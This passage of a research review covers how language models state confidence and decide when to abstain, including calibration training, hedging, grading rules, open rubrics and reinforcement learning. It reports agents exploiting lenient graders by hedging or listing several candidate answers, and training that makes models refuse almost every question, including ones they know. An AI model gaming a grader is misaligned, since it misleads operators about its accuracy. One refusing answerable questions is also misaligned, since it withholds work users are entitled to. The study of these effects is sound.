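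Training with the Brier term also made the model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. This is commonly measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. On HotpotQA, AUROC was 0.50 after ordinary training, no better than chance, and 0.69 with the Brier term. Prompting alone helped much less. When Damani and colleagues asked the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

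A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right, came close on HotpotQA with a calibration error of 0.07. On mathematics it separated right from wrong answers better than the model's own confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. The classifier is a second large model that has to run alongside the first, but an operator could train one without changing the agent. When the model trained with the Brier term answered the same unfamiliar question several times, its confidence in the different answers still often added up to more than 1, although only one could be right. Che and colleagues have since trained models with a weight of 2, and their results are discussed with the other problems of training on a score.

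### What an untrained model's confidence measures

Operators who can't train an agent have to work with the confidence it states, which is often close to the maximum. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which models' stated confidence averaged 94% across tasks, regardless of how good their explanations were.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether the confidence a model reports is an estimate of being right. Eight models answered questions and then rated their confidence in a separate step. Each model then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. On a hard multiple-choice test, more than 98% of Gemma 4 31B's ratings were 100.

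Noise alone could produce this gap. Suppose a model's rating is a noisy estimate of its chance of being right, and the model abstains whenever the rating is below some cut-off. The rating would then predict abstention almost perfectly, but would predict correctness only as well as the noise allowed. Kumaran tested this explanation in the four models that did not reason step by step. The test removed from each rating whatever could be accounted for by the probability the model had assigned to its chosen option, which tracks correctness better. What remained still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49). So part of the rating seems to reflect a readiness to stand by the answer that has little to do with whether the answer is right.

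The evidence is weaker for reasoning models, because their uncertainty is spread over a long chain of text and the probability of the final option captures only part of it. In four of seven comparisons, their stated confidence was the better guide to correctness. In every test, models of both kinds abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones. So a low rating still suggests that an answer may be wrong, but a high one partly reflects the model's willingness to commit to an answer.

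If confidence and willingness to answer are closely tied, an operator may gain little by applying the threshold instead of letting the agent decide. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches at the same coverage on questions about obscure facts. When the operator applied a threshold to GPT-5 mini's stated confidence, 32.3% of the answers used were wrong. When the model chose for itself, under a prompt that asked for its confidence, set out payoffs and gave principles about truthfulness, 35.5% were wrong. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, the model's own choices were better. Applying the threshold afterwards is more flexible, but these results don't show that it is reliably more accurate.

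### Hedging in words

Most agents report in prose and express doubt with phrases like "probably" or "I think" rather than a number. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) examined how five open models used such phrases unprompted. The models answered 142 factual questions twice, once in complete form and once with a key detail missing, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" About three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but the wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56.

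Under the penalty rule, an operator with L = 1 should withhold the hedged answers, of which 36% were right, and use the others, of which about 60% were right. At L = 3, neither group reaches the 75% threshold, and the operator can't use the wording to pick out a safer subset. The operator also couldn't tell from the hedging when a model had guessed the missing detail. Models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to the incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Sadi and colleagues had told the models to answer accurately and concisely, which may have discouraged hedging.

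A model might still use these words consistently in its own way, with "perhaps" always marking the same level of doubt. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 datasets. They estimated a model's underlying confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and counting how many contradicted it. They then averaged this confidence for each hedging word on one dataset and used the average to predict the model's confidence elsewhere. The predictions were typically off by 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets. Most models seemed to rank the words fairly consistently, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. Without the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings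 on different datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. So an operator who learns what an agent means by "probably" on one kind of task can't assume that it means the same on another.

### How a lenient grader turns hedges into points

Hedging raises an agent's expected score when the grader gives credit for any response that contains the right answer. Suppose an agent has three candidate answers, each with a 30% chance of being right. At L = 3, its expected score is 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = −1.8 points if it commits to one of them. If it lists all three and the grader accepts the list, its expected score is 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 points. This is better than the score for abstaining, although the operator still has to find out which candidate is right.

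Common graders can accept answers that hedge by naming several candidates. The original SimpleQA grading instructions, reproduced in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), allow hedging and guessing as long as the response fully includes the right answer and nothing incorrect. The grading model must then decide whether a candidate that the response mentions but rejects counts as incorrect information. The grader in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) accepts any answer that contains the reference answer with other words around it. Taken literally, this rule would pass a list of three cities if one of them was right.

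For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had a model grade each response ten times, then read the responses whose grades varied most to find what confuses graders. Soft refusals and hedges were among the recurring problems. Under their revised instructions, a response that lists several candidates is graded on the one it finally commits to. If it commits to none, it counts as not attempted, as does a number too vague to confirm or contradict, such as "around 100k" or "more than 50k". They also attach an accepted range to numerical answers where exactness doesn't matter, so that reasonably precise answers aren't penalized. Under the penalty rule, vague answers and uncommitted lists would score 0, the same as "I don't know".

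These classifications can change a rating considerably. In tests by Haas and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 answered 19.2% of the questions correctly and left 64.5% unattempted by this standard. If a lenient grader gave credit for one in ten of the unattempted ones, the model's accuracy would rise by about a third.

Graders can also be too harsh. When two members of Sadi's team graded the models' replies themselves, they marked as wrong many that only asked for the missing detail. They agreed on all 19 such replies in the sample they both scored, but both were misapplying the rubric. A later review reclassified 247 replies as abstentions. At L = 3, the agent would have lost 3 points for each of these sensible questions that was marked wrong.

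Requiring one committed answer stops agents from gaining points by listing several, but "I think it was 1912" still gets the same grade as "It was 1912", so an agent can attach "I think" to every answer or to none. To score these hedges, the operator can publish a fixed scale that assigns a probability to each phrase. If "almost certainly" stands for 0.95, "probably" for 0.75 and "about even" for 0.5, the best phrase under the Brier score is the one closest to the agent's true probability. For a medium task at 0.6 that is "about even", which loses 0.01 points on average compared with stating the exact number. The scale needs phrases on both sides of any threshold the operator uses, so this one would not help with elevators.

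*Check The Scoreboard* also tried models on a similar scheme from education, which has three confidence levels. A right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 points, and a wrong one loses 0, 2 or 6. If the agent has probability q of being right, the expected scores are q, 4q − 2 and 9q − 6, so it should choose the middle level when q is between two thirds and 0.8, and the top level above that. The models stated high confidence on easier tests and lower confidence on a set of graduate-level questions, so they had some sense of difficulty. Because a wrong answer at the lowest level loses nothing, the scheme never gives an agent a reason to abstain.

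If an agent won't keep to a fixed vocabulary, the operator can grade content and wording separately. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a group of language models to rate the confidence a sentence expresses, from 0 to 100, based on its wording alone. The models are given examples of phrases that people have rated, which helps match their scores to how readers would understand the text. An operator could use that rating as c in the Brier score and have another grader decide Y. An agent trained against these raters would learn to choose words that the raters interpret correctly, but its users might interpret them differently.

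Even when c is an exact number, a proper score rewards the agent for predicting the grader's decision, which may differ from the truth. Che and colleagues warn that a language-model judge that sometimes credits hedged text weakens the incentive in proportion to how often it does this. If the grader accepts one in ten wrong answers, an agent with a 0.6 chance of being right gets its best expected score by stating 0.64. Strict graders lead agents to state lower probabilities instead. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), exact matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones, and these errors reversed the ranking of two confidence rules. With a grader that rejects correct answers at that rate, an agent that is 95% sure gets its best expected score by stating 0.55.

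An operator can correct for this by having people check a sample of the grades. Suppose the grader rejects a share m of right answers and accepts a share v of wrong ones, whatever the task. The agent's best report is then r = q(1 − m) + (1 − q)v, so the operator can recover the true probability q as (r − v)/(1 − m − v). A looser matching rule in the same experiment rejected 19 of the 115 correct answers and accepted 2 of the 26 wrong ones. Under that rule, a report of 0.80 would correspond to a q of about 0.95, though 26 wrong answers are too few to estimate v precisely.

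## Telling agents the scoring rule and testing whether they follow it

An agent can respond to a penalty for wrong answers only if it was trained on that penalty or the prompt mentions it. A loose instruction may achieve very little. Researchers at OpenAI asked a leading open model for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The instruction didn't specify how sure the model had to be. If the prompt states the penalty as a number, the agent can work out how sure it needs to be, and the operator can test whether it abstains more when the penalty rises.

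### The case against accuracy leaderboards

Kalai and colleagues argue that models make up facts because of how they learn, and keep doing it because of how developers score them. A model first learns by predicting the next word in a huge body of text. It can learn spelling from patterns, but it can't use patterns to work out a birthday it has never seen. In a simplified setting, they prove that the model invents facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get those wrong.

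Kalai and colleagues show that a model's error rate when generating text is at least roughly twice its error rate when classifying statements as true or false. Their proof counts a statement as classified true if the model gives it more than a certain minimum probability. If a birthday never appeared in the training text, no classifier can tell it from the 364 false dates. The result holds even if the training text has no mistakes and includes plenty of "I don't know" replies. But it applies only to models whose probabilities match those of the training text in a weak sense, so later training can reduce the errors by teaching a model to abstain more often than the text does.

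Accuracy scores work against that later training. Developers choose data, algorithms and model designs partly by their results on well-known benchmarks. Under accuracy scoring, an abstention earns zero, just like a wrong answer, so a method that turns wrong answers into abstentions doesn't raise the score, and it lowers the score if it also removes a few right answers. OpenAI therefore thinks adding a few uncertainty tests beside the main leaderboards is not enough, and wants the main leaderboards to stop rewarding lucky guesses.

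Kalai and colleagues propose the open rubric, a scoring rule stated in the question itself. A closed rubric leaves the scoring unstated. One open rubric tells the model to abstain if its chance of being right is below 75%, and adds that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer. This is equivalent to a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer. Open rubrics can still measure plain accuracy by telling the model to always make its best guess.

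### What changed when four frontier models saw the rule

When Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, the models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. The researchers also asked the questions with stated penalties of 0 and 1, and with no stated rule. They scored each model with and without a consistency check, in which the model answers the question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. A check like this could have caught the invented birthdays.

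The table shows average points per question. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is the model's score alone and the second is its score with the check. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reproduces the figures for penalties of 3 and 9, which are for the models alone.

| Model | Unstated, L = 0 | Unstated, L = 1 | Stated, L = 0 | Stated, L = 1 | Stated, L = 3 | Stated, L = 9 |
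|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

With the rule unstated, the check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But for Gemini, wrong answers (accuracy minus the score at L = 1) fell from 28% to 9%, while right answers fell from 71% to 61%. The check would raise the scores of all four models if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about half a point.

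With the rule stated, the check helped every model at every penalty. At a penalty of 0, where the rule was never to abstain, it helped because the model picked the better of its two answers. That gain shows that a method can adapt to a stated rule, not that abstaining improved accuracy. The experiment also doesn't measure how strongly developers respond to accuracy scores. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its SimpleQA accuracy was lower than that of the older o4-mini.

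At a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised the unaided models' scores by between 0.03 and 0.20 points. The check without a stated rule did better than stating the rule for Gemini and GPT-5, and about equally well for the other two. It also took more computation, since each question needed two answers and a comparison.

At penalties of 3 and 9, the unaided models would have scored higher by never answering, so their scores put a limit on how accurate their answers were. At a penalty of 9, the best model averaged −1.01 per question, which means at most 80% of its answers were right. The other three models scored lower. Under the rule, models were supposed to answer only when they had at least a 90% chance of being right. They abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

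Stating the rule also helps separate what a model knows from how cautious it is. Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it always to guess, because it had been abstaining on about a third of the questions. Under the same instruction, GPT-5-mini went from leaving 63.2% of questions unanswered to leaving 1.5%, and it overtook o4-mini, with 21.8% right against 20.2%. If its answers to the questions it had already attempted stayed much the same, only about 9% of its extra guesses were right, so its earlier abstentions were mostly sensible.

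### Mentioning abstention and raising the penalty

A model might abstain more under a stated rule because it responds to the penalty, or because the prompt mentions that it can abstain. Zong and colleagues varied the payoffs in their I-CALM prompt, with and without the prompt's principles about truthfulness, and tested GPT-5 mini on the 14,267 questions of PopQA, many of them about obscure facts. They also had the model give its best guess after each abstention, to check whether it had been right to abstain.

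The table shows the results when a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. The threshold comes from the earlier formula for rules that combine a penalty with a reward for abstaining.

| Points for abstaining | Threshold | Coverage, payoffs only | Wrong among answers | Coverage, with principles | Wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 0.5 | 84.8% | 48.6% | | |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 68.8% | 41.6% | 58.9% | 36.7% |
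| 0.4 | 0.7 | 68.9% | 41.8% | 56.4% | 35.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 68.2% | 41.8% | 59.1% | 37.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 64.8% | 40.0% | 60.5% | 37.9% |

Adding the smallest reward for abstaining cut coverage by 16 points, but quadrupling that reward cut it by only 4 more. Adding the principles, which contain no numbers, to the prompt cut coverage by 4 to 13 points. With them, coverage was slightly higher at the strictest threshold than at the loosest. At a threshold of 0.9, about four in ten answers were still wrong, so either the size of the reward had little effect on when the model answered, or the model badly overestimated its chance of being right on many of the answers it gave.

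The model also seemed to respond little to extreme payoffs. With a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer and a reward of 0.4 for abstaining, it should have answered only when it was more than 99% confident, yet 42.5% of its answers were wrong, about the same as with a penalty of 1. When abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer only 1, the model should never have answered, but it still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right.

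A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure had a large and unpredictable effect. GPT-5 mini answered only 29% of the questions and withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, answered 0.2%. Asking the model to state its confidence seems to protect against abstaining too often. When Zong and colleagues removed that request from the full I-CALM prompt, the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell from 56% to 25%.

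Moon separated the two effects more cleanly by testing four small open models (OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B), each saved at three stages of training, for 12 versions in total. They answered 500 short factual questions with no rule and with Kalai and colleagues' rule at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Moon ran every condition with and without the added line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

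| Prompt | No rule | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line raised abstention by about 70 points at each threshold, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 slightly lowered abstention in both rows. Two paraphrases of the rule, tested at a threshold of 0.75, led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Asking the model to say "I don't know" when it didn't know, without giving a threshold, led to 55%.

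The overall rates don't show reversals on single questions. If a model's estimate of its chances of being right stays the same, it should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a stricter one. On a larger set of 1,000 questions and five thresholds, models did this on an average of 13.5% of questions, and the released OLMo 3 did it on 40.1%. The experiment can't rule out that the stated threshold itself changed the models' estimates.

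Moon then showed models their own earlier answers, told them how likely each was to be right, stated the rule and asked whether to give the answer. For chances between 60% and 85%, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should change the decision from yes to no. The models' average probability of giving the answer fell by only about 4 percentage points more in these cases than in cases where the decision should stay the same. Following the rule perfectly would make that difference 100 points, and even a fairly gradual response centred on the right thresholds would make it about 22. Some of the models gave their own opinion of the answer about as much weight as the supplied probability, so they may have rejected that probability rather than misapplied the rule.

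Larger models did somewhat better, but their ability to use a probability they were given didn't carry over to judging their own answers. Qwen3-14B reached a difference of 46 points when Moon supplied the probability. When it had to judge its own chances, with the added line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention rate by only 3.4 points. The frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues did respond to the threshold, so Moon's flat results may not apply to them. Zong and colleagues' results suggest at least one commercial model responds much more to the offer of a reward than to its size.

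### Testing an agent at several penalties

An operator can run a similar test on questions with known answers that resemble the agent's real work. First, the operator tells the agent to answer every question and say how confident it is, then grades the answers. This shows what the agent knows and how well it can judge its own answers. Next, the operator asks the same questions in fresh conversations under several penalties, changing only the numbers in the prompt. The prompt should give an exact phrase for abstaining. Moon's prompt didn't, and while 12.7% of replies abstained in their first sentence, the grader counted another 7.7% as abstentions although their first sentence didn't say so.

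To measure the effect of mentioning abstention, the operator does two more runs, one with the abstention phrase but no scoring rule and one with neither. The operator then plots coverage against the threshold. As the threshold rises, coverage should fall or stay level, and the agent shouldn't start answering questions it declined before. Some reversals may be random. When Moon gave the released OLMo 3 each question five times with the same prompt and random sampling, it made the same decision all five times on only 45% of questions. The operator therefore has to repeat some runs at the same penalty to estimate how many reversals happen by chance.

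The ideal curve shows how many questions the agent should answer at each threshold. The operator estimates it by replacing each stated confidence with the share of answers at that confidence that were right, then counting the answers for which this share is above the threshold. The ideal column below shows the result for the invented 1,000 tasks. The other columns show two agents with the same knowledge. The first is overconfident. It follows the rule but believes it has a 0.8 chance of being right on the medium tasks, when its true chance is 0.6. The second answers only the easy tasks whenever the prompt mentions a penalty, however small.

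| Penalty L | Threshold t | Ideal coverage | Overconfident agent | Agent that ignores the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 85% | 85% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 60% | 85% | 60% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Each flawed agent departs from the ideal at only one penalty. An operator who tested only at 0 and 9 would think both agents were perfect, and one who tested at 0, 3 and 9 would still miss the flaw in the agent that ignores the size of the penalty. The ideal curve therefore helps in choosing the penalties, which should lie on both sides of each point where coverage ought to drop.

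Drawing a second curve from the agent's stated confidence, without conversion, helps find the cause of a mismatch. The overconfident agent matches this curve, so it needs better calibration, or the operator can compensate by stating a stricter threshold. An agent that matches neither curve isn't applying the threshold to the confidence it reports, and changing the threshold may have no effect.

Moon found a large gap between how often models should answer and how often they do. Moon measured confidence by asking each model in a separate conversation whether its answer was true, rather than using its stated confidence, and converted the probability it gave to "True" using graded answers. By that measure, the 12 models should have answered 46% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. With the added line they answered between 7% and 9% at every threshold, and without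 it between 76% and 81%. Using the converted probabilities to decide which questions to answer, instead of leaving the decision to the models with the added line, gained 0.13 points per question at a penalty of 1 and much less at a penalty of 3.

The conversion has to be fitted on questions similar to those it will be applied to. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and applied it to PopQA, the outside threshold let through 29% of answers at 0.75 and scored below zero. Fitting it also takes a fair number of graded answers. For the released OLMo 3, an outside threshold at the same level lost points when fitted on 100 graded questions and gained some when fitted on 200.

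The operator needs to plot both coverage and score across the whole range of penalties. An agent can match the ideal coverage curve while declining the wrong questions. At a penalty of 3, an agent that answered the ideal 60% of the 1,000 tasks but chose them at random would score −36 instead of 480. An agent can also score well at one penalty without adjusting to changes in the penalty. OLMo 2 32B averaged 0.33 points per question at a penalty of 3 because its usual level of caution happened to suit that penalty. It abstained on 40%, 36% and 37% of questions as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9.

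### When nobody states a penalty

Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are closer to real use, because people rarely include a confidence threshold in their questions. When no rule was stated in their tests, models varied widely in how often they abstained on SimpleQA questions, from about 1% for Gemini 3 Pro to 4% for Grok 4, 7% for GPT-5 and 33% for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer could train a model to respond perfectly to stated penalties but still guess when none is stated. That model would do very well on open rubrics, but ordinary users would see no improvement.

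The objection is weaker for an operator who writes the agent's prompts and can state a penalty in every one. Even then, the agent may hand work to another agent or talk to customers without passing the rule on. The run with no rule and no mention of abstaining shows what to expect in those cases, so its results should count in the rating if such cases are common.

Kalai and colleagues suggest that closed rubrics could also test whether a model can judge how serious an error would be. An operator could ask for an elevator's capacity twice, once for a trivia quiz and once for the sign inside the elevator, without mentioning points. An agent that understands the stakes should need more confidence to answer for the sign. To score the results, the operator would still have to decide how much worse an error is in each setting, which Kalai and colleagues note is hard. OpenAI's published guidelines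 for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they don't give any numbers.

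## Training agents on the score, and why some stop answering

A developer can train a model on the score so that it learns when to abstain. Stating the penalty only in the prompt leaves the model itself unchanged, and most models tested so far adjust to it too little. In some experiments, training on the score more than halved the error rate without reducing the number of right answers. In others, the model declined almost every question, including ones it could still get right.

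### How training uses the score

In reinforcement learning, the model answers a training question several times with some randomness, a grader scores each response, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely. Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with the others in its group (all the responses to the same question). It subtracts the group's average score from the response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the response's advantage. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A separate term, the KL penalty, penalizes the model for moving its probabilities away from those of the original model.

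Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it right once, wrong five times and abstains twice. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the average score is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71. An answer's advantage is its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. This is 2.1 for the right answer, 0.7 for each abstention and −0.7 for each wrong answer, so training favours both answering correctly and abstaining. With four right answers and two wrong, the average would be 0.25 and each abstention would have an advantage of −0.3. Training favours abstaining whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, which matches the threshold of 0.5 for a penalty of 1. Under plain accuracy scoring, abstentions and wrong answers have the same advantage, so training never favours "I don't know" over a guess.

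### Where training reduced errors

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained small open models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, using GRPO with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with access to retrieved documents. The last column is the score per 100 questions, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

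| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Abstentions scored as errors | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| Abstentions scored 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

Scoring abstentions as 0 instead of −1 lowered accuracy by less than 4 points and the error rate by 20 points. On a subset of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model abstained on 84.5% and got the rest wrong. It still answered most grade-school maths problems, which were not part of its training, getting 84.6% right and abstaining on 2.7%. A model trained with an older method, which fine-tunes it to say "I don't know" to questions it has repeatedly failed, abstained on 91.3% of the same problems.

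In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the score for abstaining while keeping 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. They trained two small models, Granite 2B and Qwen3 4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Before training, and without an "I don't know" option, Granite got 46.8% right and Qwen3 got 67.5%. The threshold column uses the earlier formula for combining a penalty with credit for abstaining.

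| Score for abstaining | Threshold | Granite right | Granite wrong | Granite abstained | Qwen right | Qwen wrong | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15% | 6% | 78% | 55.7% | 27% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

With the highest score for abstaining, Qwen's error rate fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its rate of right answers also fell by almost 20 percentage points. Granite stopped answering altogether. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but the jump in Granite's abstentions from 7% to 78% is far too large to be noise.

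The opposite problem appeared on open-ended maths. Before training, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of these problems, so the algorithm had almost no abstentions to reward, and the trained model never abstained. Jha and colleagues then tried fine-tuning Granite before reinforcement learning, using examples in which a random 30% of the answers read "I don't know". The resulting model abstained on 39% of the problems but got only 35% right, compared with 66% after reinforcement learning alone.

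### How training can silence a model

Granite stopped answering in the two runs where its original accuracy was below the threshold. In the other six runs in the table, the model started above the threshold and abstained on at most 41% of questions. Che and colleagues explain why starting below the threshold matters. They show that a model can collapse into refusing every question when three conditions hold: answering every question loses points on average, the decision to answer depends on parameters shared across questions, and abstaining is a separate action that the model chooses during training.

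Let p be the probability that the model answers a question, and let v = ln(p/(1 − p)) be the same quantity as log-odds. Training adjusts v. If the model's answer has probability q of being right, answering earns m = q − L(1 − q) on average and abstaining earns 0. With a basic form of reinforcement learning that doesn't normalize scores, the average push on v is

p(1 − p) × [m − β(v − v₀)],

where v₀ is the original model's value and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The term m pushes towards answering when answering pays, and the other term pulls the model back towards its original behaviour.

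If each question's v could be trained separately, it would settle at v₀ + m/β. With a small β, the model would then answer nearly all the questions where m is positive and few of the others, as intended. But a language model computes every v with the same parameters, so a change that makes it answer less often when m is negative can also make it answer less often when m is positive.

The invented 1,000 tasks show how this could happen. At L = 3, answering everything scores −60, while answering only the 600 easy tasks would score 480. Training therefore pushes a model that starts by answering everything to answer less, on average. If the model is poor at telling easy tasks from hard ones, it becomes less likely to answer the easy ones too.

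Once p is small, the factor p(1 − p) makes recovery difficult. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. Because this factor multiplies the whole expression, it shrinks both the learning signal and the pull back to the original model. If p is 0.001 and the algorithm draws eight responses per question, 99.2% of the groups contain only abstentions. Every response in them scores 0, so these groups provide nothing to learn from.

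The KL penalty may also be too weak to keep a model answering in the first place. For a model that originally answers 88% of questions, the penalty for never answering is β × ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1β per question, which is 0.02 points at β = 0.01. On the 1,000 tasks at L = 3, a model that answers a random 88% loses about 0.05 points per task, so never answering is still a net gain.

### Testing the explanation on language models

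The proof covers simplified models, so Che and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mixture of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong. They chose the mixture so that answering everything would lose points. The model's first token had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could measure the exact probability of answering.

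The researchers tracked 500 separate questions that the model knew well. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs, and by step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. The model had kept the knowledge, since it was still right 94% to 97% of the time when the researchers forced it to answer.

A control run showed that the model had learned to refuse easy questions because of its errors on hard ones. The researchers repeated the training with the same random choices but removed the reward signal from the questions the model usually got wrong. The median probability of answering the 500 easy questions then stayed at 1.000.

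Qwen2.5 7B, a larger model from the same family, partly recovered, while the smaller model showed no recovery in 8,000 steps. The larger model began more cautiously, answering about half the questions it knew when it could abstain. It still collapsed by step 10 and answered about one in 10,000 of those questions for roughly 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900 it started answering again, and its median probability of answering returned to 1.0, though the average reached only 0.65. The researchers ran this model once.

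These experiments show that the collapse can happen in a real language model, but not how common it is. Che and colleagues built the question mixture to meet their condition, and they didn't test refusals written in the model's own words.

### How normalization can erase the penalty

In their full training runs, Che and colleagues used an algorithm without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, to make sure that this normalization wasn't causing the collapse. Normalization can also make training insensitive to the size of the penalty, which is a separate problem.

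Suppose a model has become so reluctant to answer that a group of G responses contains one answer and G − 1 abstentions, which score 0. If the answer scores r, the group's average is r/G and its standard deviation is |r|√(G − 1)/G. The answer's advantage is therefore √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong. With eight responses that is 2.6 or −2.6, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. If the answer is right with probability q, its average advantage is proportional to q − (1 − q), so the model learns to answer when q is above 0.5, whatever threshold the operator intended.

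At L = 3, the model should leave the medium tasks (q = 0.6) unanswered. If it answers them often, the penalty works as intended and training makes answering less likely, but if it answers them very rarely, the normalized signal makes answering more likely. Che and colleagues show that these effects balance at an answering rate on the order of 1/G, where G is the number of samples per question, so G partly determines how often the model answers.

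The penalty also has no effect when a group contains no abstentions, because normalizing only right and wrong answers gives the same advantages for any L. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, describe a similar cancellation that happens without dividing by the standard deviation. Their rule scores a right answer 1 − t and a wrong one −t, so raising the threshold t lowers the score of every answer by the same amount. If every response in a group is an answer, subtracting the average removes that change, so the model can learn about the threshold only from groups that mix answers and abstentions.

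Groups that contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers have the reverse effect, because any score for abstaining that is even slightly better than the score for an error gives the abstentions a positive advantage. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that, among the groups that affect how often a model abstains, these were the most common early in training. They call the result an "abstention trap": the model learns to abstain before it has found the right answers it could give. In their tests with Llama 3.1 8B, training on 64 questions at a time led to 100% abstention, at which point learning stopped.

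This may explain an abrupt change reported in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, which trained separate copies of Qwen2.5 7B with different scores for abstaining. At −1, the same score as an error, the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9, coverage dropped sharply, even though that score only favors abstaining when confidence is below 0.05. Raising the score further, up to 0, changed coverage little and not always in the expected direction.

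In a group with four wrong answers scored −1 and four abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of exactly 1 whether it scores −0.9 or 0. So scoring a tenth of a point more than a wrong answer has the same effect as scoring a full point more. The score for abstaining still matters if the group includes right answers, but on many questions the agent never gives a right answer.

### Why the results differ

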